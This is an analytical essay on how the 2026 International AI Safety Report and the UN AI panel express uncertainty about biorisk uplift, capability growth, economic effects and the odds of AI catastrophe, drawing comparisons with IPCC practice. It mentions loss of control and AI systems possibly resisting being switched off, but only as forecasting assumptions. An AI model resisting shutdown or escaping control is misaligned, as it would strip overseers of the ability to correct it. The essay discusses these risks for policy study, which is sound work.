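Evidence about biological weapons comes partly from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI and without it. Bengio and colleagues report conflicting results. One recent study found that AI without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with using only the internet. Earlier studies found small effects or none, and most of those effects were not statistically significant.

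The results might differ because samples were small, the participants may not have been representative, and AI improved so quickly that studies soon went out of date. Researchers also cannot measure the danger directly, because an experiment in making a weapon could break the law or an international treaty. Instead, they test safer tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

The Safety Report has many figures on what AI can do. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But knowing how to fix a protocol is only one step towards a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations might understate or overstate the risk. The Safety Report also describes a debate about who benefits most from AI. If AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient, it adds fewer potential attackers than if it enables novices.

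The UN panel addresses the same question in one sentence, in its list of evidence gaps. It says studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood". The sentence gives no figure and cites no studies. Unlike the Safety Report, the UN report does not mention that the studies disagreed or explain why.

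### The pace of progress

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts and scenarios to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. With the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), they set out four ways AI could develop by 2030.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
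| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible and gave none a probability. Unlike the IPCC's storylines, which describe only severe outcomes, the scenarios cover the whole range of expert opinion. A government can check whether its plans would work in each, but without probabilities it can't tell how much to spend on preparing for the fourth, or whether the OECD considers that scenario nearly as probable as the third or far less probable.

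Bengio and colleagues do give numbers for one question about acceleration. A pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasters must be the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20%. So the superforecasters' lower figure partly reflected doubt that AI would become that capable.

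Bengio and colleagues reported both medians in two sentences, without averaging them or choosing one, so readers can see how large the disagreement is and who disagreed. This is close to an option the IPCC had in 2013, which was to print a separate value for each line of evidence. In most other places, Bengio and colleagues write only that "experts disagree" or that "some expect" one thing and others another, so readers can't tell a view held by nearly everyone from one held by a few researchers.

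Published forecasts can also be checked. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported a top FrontierMath score of 88%. The two reports may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI had apparently passed the experts' central estimate for 2030 about four years early. This is a good reason to be careful with expert medians, and nobody could have discovered the gap if the experts had only called progress "uncertain".

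The UN panel found that progress had not slowed and was possibly accelerating. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. The difference between four and seven months compounds over time. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person half an hour. After four years of doubling every seven months, it could do tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days. If the length doubled every four months instead, it could do tasks of 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work.

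The panel's section on possible future trajectories describes short-, medium- and long-term developments that lead to self-improving AI and "exponential acceleration", but no path on which progress stalls. Bengio was more open about the disagreement at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some researchers believe AI has reached a plateau, while others think the exponential trend will probably continue. He knew of no evidence for a plateau, but accepted that companies' progress could stall the next month. He argued that governments need decisions that are robust to all of these scenarios.

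### One median for the economy

The United Nations panel handled economic forecasts differently. It noted that they span an order of magnitude, listed several, and then used the median from a large expert survey as a reference point. Most of the forecasts are for total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The right-hand column below converts them to yearly rates.

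| Forecast | As the panel gives it | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | AI adds under 1% to productivity over 10 years | Under 0.1% |
| Intermediate | GDP is 5–7% higher after 10 years | 0.5–0.7% |
| Full automation | Output rises about tenfold, no date given | Unknown |
| Survey median for the US | AI contributes about 1.2% a year by 2030 | 1.2% |
| The same survey, if AI advances rapidly | 1.9–2.0% a year | 1.9–2.0% |

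The panel's description of the range fits only the first two forecasts. If the full-automation scenario counts, the effects run from under 1% to about 900%, nearly three orders of magnitude. A footnote also cites two figures from Goldman Sachs that do not obviously match, a 7% increase in global GDP and a rise of 1.5 percentage points in annual productivity growth over a decade. An extra 1.5% a year compounds to 16% in ten years, and the panel does not reconcile the two figures.

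In yearly terms, the anchor of an extra 1.2% is well above all the conventional forecasts on the list, though one would expect an anchor to fall within the range. It would raise productivity by about 13% over a decade, roughly twice the intermediate estimates.

The panel may have misdescribed the 1.2% figure. In the main text, it is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in the footnote it is total productivity growth, most of which might happen without AI. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year anyway, AI would add only 0.4 points a year, or about 4% over a decade, slightly below the intermediate estimates. The figure can therefore support either an optimistic or a fairly modest view of AI.

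The main text also attributes the median to economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, but the footnote attributes it to economists alone. If the footnote is right, the panel published the economists' median and left out the other groups' answers. The Safety Report's figures of 20% and 8% show how far such groups can differ.

Even a correct median would reveal little about the spread of opinion, but the panel's footnote includes a useful finding about it. Statisticians can divide disagreement into how much experts differ when they all assume the same scenario and how much the average answer changes from one scenario to another. For example, if two equally probable scenarios have average forecasts of 1.2% and 2.0%, each average is 0.4 percentage points from their midpoint, so the variance between scenarios is 0.4², or 0.16. If experts' forecasts within each scenario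 have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance within scenarios is 1.5², or 2.25. Differences within scenarios then account for 2.25 / 2.41, or 93%, of the total variance.

The survey actually found a similar result, with the vast majority of disagreement occurring within scenarios. The panel concludes that experts mainly disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI, rather than about whether AI will advance. But at the launch, Bengio told reporters the opposite, that economists typically reach different conclusions because they disagree about how AI will develop in the coming years.

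If Bengio is right, better forecasts of AI's capabilities would settle much of the economists' dispute. If the footnote is right, economists would still disagree even if they knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, and research on how firms and workers adapt would be more useful to governments.

A survey median is also not a separate line of evidence. The panel used the economists' median to anchor the range of published forecasts, but the economists had probably read those forecasts, so their median partly summarizes that range. The IPCC would have done something similar in 2013 if it had listed its conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity and then anchored them with a poll of climate scientists. Such a poll would have been informative, but it would not have shown whether the energy budget or the climate models were wrong.

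### Why biology got no number

In its closing list of evidence gaps, the United Nations panel says it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions about macroeconomic effects or biological misuse. Yet it gave a central estimate for one and no figure for the other. Surveys and forecasting tournaments had by then produced numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, but the panel used none of them in its text.

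The difference is defensible. Statistical agencies measure productivity regularly, so in a few years researchers will know roughly how accurate the economists' forecasts were. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and researchers cannot safely run the experiments that would settle the question. The panel's treatment of biology also fits the IPCC guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues for cases where authors know only the direction of a change.

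But the panel does not give these reasons, or any others. The guidance would also have required it to state its confidence that AI lowers the barriers, and to explain publicly how it reached that view. Without a stated rule, a reader can't tell whether the panel omitted a figure for biological risk because it found the available estimates too weak, because its members could not agree, or because nobody suggested including one in the month and a half they had for writing.

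### Should the panel have led with its disagreements?

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They pointed out that its mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, and that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree. They thought the report should have put contested questions in the foreground. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

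They proposed three changes to how the panel reports its conclusions:

- It should publish its method, including what counts as a consensus and what happens to minority positions.
- Where members disagree, it should present the competing views and the basis for each.
- It should use calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each view.

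They also wanted records of the panel's deliberations and of its responses to expert feedback.

The criticism is a little unfair on two points. First, Tucker and colleagues quote the panel as noting that "no member endorses every point", but the panel wrote only that it expected no member to do so. Second, the panel does report some disagreements. For example, it notes that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while Danish data showed almost no effect, and it suggests that differences between institutions explain the difference in results.

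That disagreement is between published studies, and the panel does not report how its own members differ. This hardly matters for employment, because readers can compare the studies themselves. For loss of control, few outcomes can be measured, so much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same laboratory results. A panel that reports only conflicts between studies will miss most of this disagreement over interpretation.

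At the launch, Ressa had already described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and as the minimum on which all the members agreed. She said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the members had sought middle ground. Her account differs from the panel's disclaimer, which does not claim that everyone agreed on everything.

A more serious problem with her account is that negotiation can remove reassuring claims as easily as alarming ones. Suppose 10 members of a panel put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 20 put it at 5% and 10 put it at 30%. All 40 can agree that the chance is at least 1%, which is the floor. The median is 5% and the average about 10%, so governments that hear only the floor will underestimate how worried the panel is. But all 40 can also agree that the chance is at most 30%. Readers who see only the agreed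 text can't know which kind of claim negotiation removed more often. Tucker and colleagues thought the report already gave catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the everyday harms of existing AI.

Bengio had accepted much of the critics' principle months earlier. In a February session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026), he said that a scientific synthesis should recognise where experts disagree as well as where they agree. He suggested that AI differs from climate because AI scientists do not always agree on what to expect or how to interpret existing research. This overstates the difference, since climate scientists disagreed on both points in 2013, at least about climate sensitivity. But they agreed on what climate sensitivity was and on the equation connecting it to the evidence, and AI researchers have no equivalent of either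 for loss of control.

Bengio also compared AI risks to climate tipping points, for which the past offers too little evidence to be certain. He argued that policymakers should pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof. In another session that day, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he urged them to prepare for every scenario that scientists consider plausible. This makes the choice of scenarios important, because a panel that publishes only what its members agree on may leave out one that a substantial minority takes seriously.

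The best excuse for the preliminary report is that the UN panel had little time. Its members, most of whom had never worked together, had less than five months between their appointment and publication, while the IPCC spends six or seven years on an assessment. Applying a calibrated vocabulary consistently takes practice. Reporting that members disagreed takes much less practice, and the panel could have done so in a sentence for each major risk.

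The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027 and thematic briefs before then. Its suggested topics include child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control or biological misuse. Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. If the panel uses a brief to cover a fast-moving, disputed risk, readers will depend even more on the panel's own account of how far its members agreed.

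## Which IPCC choices suit estimates of AI catastrophe

For estimates of AI catastrophe, the IPCC's handling of emissions scenarios is a better model than its handling of climate sensitivity. Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet that laws can't change, but the chance of an AI catastrophe, like future emissions, depends partly on what governments and companies decide. The IPCC projects the warming under each emissions scenario without assigning the scenario a probability. Estimates of AI catastrophe also differ so widely that an official central value would depend heavily on how a panel combined them.

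### What forecasters have estimated

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its participants were superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers asked them for the probability of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period, and for the probability that AI would cause one.

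The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a newer group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines the tournament's medians with those in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

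| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each 2026 figure assumes a particular rate of progress, so neither is the median expert's overall estimate, and they can't be used to tell whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

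AI Impacts, a research group, surveys far more AI researchers about the long-term effects of AI. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

People who work on these risks give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Most people who attend such a summit already take the risk seriously, so these figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

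### How the two problems differ

Climate scientists had to agree on a definition of sensitivity before they could compare their estimates. Forecasters of AI catastrophe often answer different questions. In the 2026 panel, the median estimate was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 5%, even with rapid progress, for the death of more than 10% of humanity by the same year. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the experts' estimate of an AI disaster. The summit's question would also cover AI systems taking permanent control without killing many people, which the panel's would not.

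Defining a catastrophe by a precise death toll does not settle which catastrophes count as AI catastrophes. Some of the panel's forecasters thought AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated wars and pandemics as largely separate risks. Two people who expected the same future could therefore give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some of that difference may reflect how forecasters decide what to attribute to AI rather than how much danger AI adds.

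Forecasts of AI catastrophe also rest on less independent evidence than estimates of ECS. The ECS estimates came from thermometers, ocean probes, ice cores and simulations, which shared some assumptions but could still give conflicting results. AI forecasters mostly draw on the same laboratory tests, capability trends and published arguments. If ten forecasters all find one essay persuasive, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essay itself. Sherwood and colleagues could narrow the range for ECS by combining separate lines of evidence, but a panel that combined ten such forecasts in the same way would count one argument ten times.

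In 2013 the conflicting central values for ECS were 2.0 and 3.2°C, a ratio of 1.6. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 was 35 times as high. Individuals differ even more than these group medians do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

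The most important difference is that people can change the risk of AI catastrophe. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe has to guess at decisions like this. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out. Even so, a forecaster who had learned nothing new about the technology could reasonably have given a different probability of catastrophe on 13 June than on 9 June.

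### Why emissions scenarios have no probabilities

When the IPCC projected future emissions, it had to deal with a risk that depends on human choices. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, contained 40 scenarios built with six computer models. The report argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them, and that the full set best represented the uncertainty.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that efforts to combat global warming had to begin with an assessment of how likely it was. The IPCC later summarised his side of the dispute in AR4, saying that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases in such judgements.

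Two months later, two of the scenario report's authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts that the scenario authors had resisted pressure to name a "most likely" scenario, partly because technology and society are reflexive. In a reflexive system, people respond to beliefs about the future, including published forecasts, and so change what happens.

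This is a problem for a forecaster. Suppose, for example, that governments will adopt strict rules on AI only if a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that the rules would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. If the panel announces 10% or more, governments act and the risk falls to 5%, so the figure turns out too high. If it announces less than 10%, they do nothing and the risk stays at 20%, so the figure turns out too low.

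The problem is less severe if governments respond gradually. Suppose each percentage point the panel announces reduces the risk by one point from a starting level of 25%. An announcement of 12.5% would then be correct. But the panel would have to predict how governments will react to its report to find that number, which is a question about politics. It could avoid this by publishing two figures, 20% without the rules and 5% with them.

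In July 2001, as Schneider had predicted, climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the answer depend on which scenarios somebody happened to write, so it is less neutral than it may look. AR6's best estimates of warming by the end of the century are 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.4°C for its low, intermediate, high and very high scenarios. Their average is 3.1°C. Leaving out the very high scenario lowers the average to 2.7°C, although nothing about the climate or the economy has changed.

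Later events also support Grubler and Nakicenovic. AR6 describes how opinion about the scenarios kept shifting. When the scenarios first appeared, critics often asked whether they overestimated emissions. After emissions grew fast in the 2000s, researchers began to ask whether the low scenarios had become unachievable. By 2021, developments in the energy sector had made the highest scenarios look improbable. Probabilities assigned in 2001 might have needed a large revision by 2010 and another, in the opposite direction, by 2020. By contrast, best estimates of ECS stayed between 2.5 and 3°C for four decades.

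In AR6, the IPCC attached no likelihood to scenarios in general, because it considered uncertainty about human choices fundamentally different from uncertainty about the climate system. It made a partial exception for the very high scenario, noting that its likelihood was considered low. Outside the IPCC's reports, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts to judge the scenarios' likelihood. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the scenarios with probabilistic simulations of the economy and found the very high one unlikely for the second half of the century. Although researchers weighted the scenarios anyway, the IPCC's policy kept those weights separate from the physical science, so anyone who disagreed with them could still use the projections.

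The IPCC's position between science and politics may have influenced its approach too. Nappo writes in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that this position has shaped the procedures for collecting and evaluating scenarios. Calling a low-emissions scenario improbable means predicting that governments will break their promises, and those governments approve the IPCC's summaries. An AI panel that published one overall probability of catastrophe would make a similar prediction about regulators, though less visibly.

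A panel does not have to treat every quantity the same way. Swart and Petersen reviewed how the IPCC handles uncertainty and concluded that its three working groups had legitimate reasons to approach it differently, because they study different problems with different kinds of information. An AI panel could give a best estimate for a benchmark score or for productivity growth but not for the chance of catastrophe, provided it explained why.

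### How the pooling rule sets the answer

A panel that wants one number has to choose a rule for combining its members' estimates. The choice hardly mattered for ECS, where the arithmetic mean of 2.0 and 3.2°C is 2.6°C and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 2.5°C.

Suppose four experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 15.3% and the median is 5.5%, halfway between the two middle answers. A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the four estimates become about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The fourth root of their product is 0.0326, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%, so the arithmetic mean is almost five times as high.

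The rules also respond differently when one expert changes position.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| The lowest falls to 0.001% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The most worried expert largely determines the arithmetic mean of a panel's estimates, while the most sceptical has almost no effect on it. With the geometric mean of odds, a single sceptic can cut the result by two-thirds by dividing their estimate by 100. The median stays the same when the highest estimate rises or the lowest falls, so exaggeration at either end doesn't affect it, but neither does a real discovery that leads one of those experts to a more extreme estimate.

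The mean is correct if the panel thinks that exactly one of the four experts understands the problem and has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all four have the same evidence and make independent errors that are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. The median suits a panel that mainly wants to report where opinion is centred. A panel usually won't know why its members disagree, and it would need to know that to choose between these rules.

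The choice of average can decide policy. Suppose a safety rule would halve the chance of a catastrophe and cost 2% as much as the catastrophe would. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 4%, because halving it would then remove more than 2 percentage points. A government would adopt the rule if it relied on the mean or the median, but reject it if it relied on the geometric mean of odds. Officials who read "the panel's estimate" in a summary might never learn that the decision depended on which average the panel used.

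### Five ways to report the same estimates

The panel could report the same four estimates in the following ways.

| Option | What the panel might publish |
|---|---|
| Range only | 0.1% to 50% |
| Central value with confidence | About 5% (the median), low confidence |
| Separate figures | About 0.5% among sceptics, 30% among those more worried |
| Probabilities conditional on policy | About 5% under present rules, 3% under stricter ones |
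| Storylines | An account of how a catastrophe could happen, without a probability |

A range without a central value worked reasonably well for ECS in 2013 because the IPCC could say how likely it was to contain the true value. A panel can't say this about a range of 0.1% to 50% for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and nobody will ever measure its true probability. The range only describes what people answered, and it will tend to widen as the panel asks more people, unless the panel leaves out the extremes. Taking the midpoint did little harm to users of AR5, but here it would give 25%, which is higher than three of the four experts accept. The range shows readers that experts disagree, but it is too wide to help them choose between policies.

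A central value with stated confidence is much easier to use, but an AI panel could claim only low confidence, and the IPCC's guidance doesn't allow a probability at that level. The IPCC relaxed this rule somewhat in 2013 for an ECS above 6°C. The panel should name its pooling rule and choose it before seeing the estimates, since members could otherwise favour whichever rule gave the answer they wanted. Even then, the pooled figure of 5.5% implies a moderate view, but none of the four experts believes anything close to it.

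Printing separate figures would have answered one of the main complaints about AR5, and the tournament's organisers did this when they published their results in July 2023. Separate figures remove the need to choose a rule for combining the groups' estimates, though the estimates within each group must still be combined. The weakness is that "experts" and "superforecasters" are kinds of people, so the labels may not explain why the groups disagree. In 2013 the labels "energy budget" and "climate models" referred to methods, so researchers knew which assumptions to examine and eventually found the bias in one of the methods.

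The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it, to learn why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, so a panel that compares superforecasters with experts may partly be comparing two outlooks on AI. It would do better to group its members' estimates by what they assume, for example about whether AI systems will be able to resist being switched off, and publish a figure for each assumption. New evidence could then support one figure over another.

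Probabilities conditional on policy come closest to the IPCC's emissions scenarios. Experts giving them don't have to guess what governments will do, and may agree more about a policy's effect than about the level of risk. If all four experts think stricter rules would halve the risk, their estimates still differ by a factor of 500, but the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all fall by about half. The panel could then report the effect of the rules with some confidence, even if its members disagreed about the risk without them. But the experts might disagree about the effect too, since a sceptic might think the rules pointless and someone very worried might think them too weak to matter.

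Conditional forecasts need careful wording. If a panel asks how likely a catastrophe is in a world with strict rules, its members may reason that governments would adopt such rules only after a frightening accident, and that such accidents are a sign of danger. Their answers could then make the rules look harmful. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel did expect warning events to prompt protective measures. The panel should instead ask how likely a catastrophe would be if governments adopted a specified rule next year, with everything else as it is now. Nobody can fully check forecasts for different policies afterwards, because at most one of the policies will be tried.

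The 2026 panel's figures are conditional on the speed of progress, which depends only partly on policy. They show that the median expert considers rapid progress more dangerous, but not whether a law to slow progress would work. The institute claims only that such scenarios partially identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

Storylines contain no probabilities. An AI panel could describe, step by step, how people might lose control of a system, and the signs that would show each step had become possible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report partly did this. Governments could use such an account to decide what to monitor, whatever they thought of the odds.

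Climate storylines had better support, however. For its 2000 scenarios, the IPCC began with narratives and then used six models to turn them into numbers. The models had biases, but they helped to show whether a narrative was internally consistent. AI researchers have no accepted model of how a catastrophe would unfold, so a storyline about AI depends much more on its authors' judgement. Vivid detail also makes a story more convincing, even though every added condition makes it less probable. A storyline that needs four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, has about a 6% chance of happening.

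An AI risk panel that uses storylines, as AR6 did, should not also use AR6's label "low-likelihood, high-impact", which would be misleading for an event that some experts give a 50% chance. The IPCC (2023) warned against equating deep uncertainty about scenarios with low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in slides for a side event at the UN climate talks.

### The case for a single number

The best argument for a single number is still Schneider's. Any official who decides how much to spend on AI safety acts as if the risk had some value, and if the panel offers none, the official will find one elsewhere. After AR5, Working Group III and the US government fell back on an older but respectable distribution for ECS. Officials looking for a substitute on AI could choose the superforecasters' 2% or the summit attendees' 25%, whichever they preferred. Others would leave the risk out of their calculations,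 which amounts to setting it at zero. A number from the panel would at least be based on a published method.

Experts can also do better than a casual guess. Millner, Calel and colleagues note in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?* that experts know their models' strengths and weaknesses and can take them into account, and that a careful interview can limit the effect of common biases. If "deep uncertainty" becomes a standard reason for giving no number, a panel may avoid the work of finding out what its members believe.

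This argument is weaker for AI than it was for climate. An official figure can displace private ones only if people trust it. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues doubted that they would, because they expected decision-makers to find probabilities most credible when they fitted their own values and priorities. Estimates of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 50%, so a minister who disliked the panel's 5% could easily find an expert to support a different figure.

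### The case for withholding one

The main argument against a single number is false precision. Lempert and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "misplaced concreteness" for the tendency to treat a number that represents an abstract idea as though it were a fact. A published estimate of 5.5% looks like a measurement, and people will compare it with the risk of a plane crash or a nuclear accident, for which engineers have failure records. Millner and colleagues question a more basic assumption, made in most studies that interview experts, that a probability completely captures what the expert believes. An expert who answers "10%" after years of research gives the same number as one who picks it for want of a better idea.

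A single figure can also distort the panel's work. Lempert and colleagues worried that scientists who are asked for probabilities would see reducing uncertainty as success, and would therefore understate it or concentrate on whatever they could measure most precisely. An AI panel might then study small accidents, which happen often enough to count, more than loss of control.

They proposed starting with the policies. Analysts would first ask under what conditions a policy would fail or do worse than another, and bring in probabilities only at the end, for the few uncertainties that could change the decision. They admitted this involves judgement too, since someone has to choose which policies and futures to examine. But the experts don't have to agree on how likely each future is before the analysis begins.

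In the invented example, the four experts' estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 50%. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the expert with the lowest estimate would pay up to 0.05 for a measure that halves the risk, and the expert with the highest would pay up to 25. All four would support such a measure if it cost less than 0.05, and none would if it cost more than 25. A panel could report both findings without giving a central value. It might find unanimous support for requiring companies to report accidents, if that were cheap and effective enough. Between the two limits, the decision depends on which expert is right. Because the upper limit is 500 times the lower one, many of the measures that governments argue about would probably fall between them.
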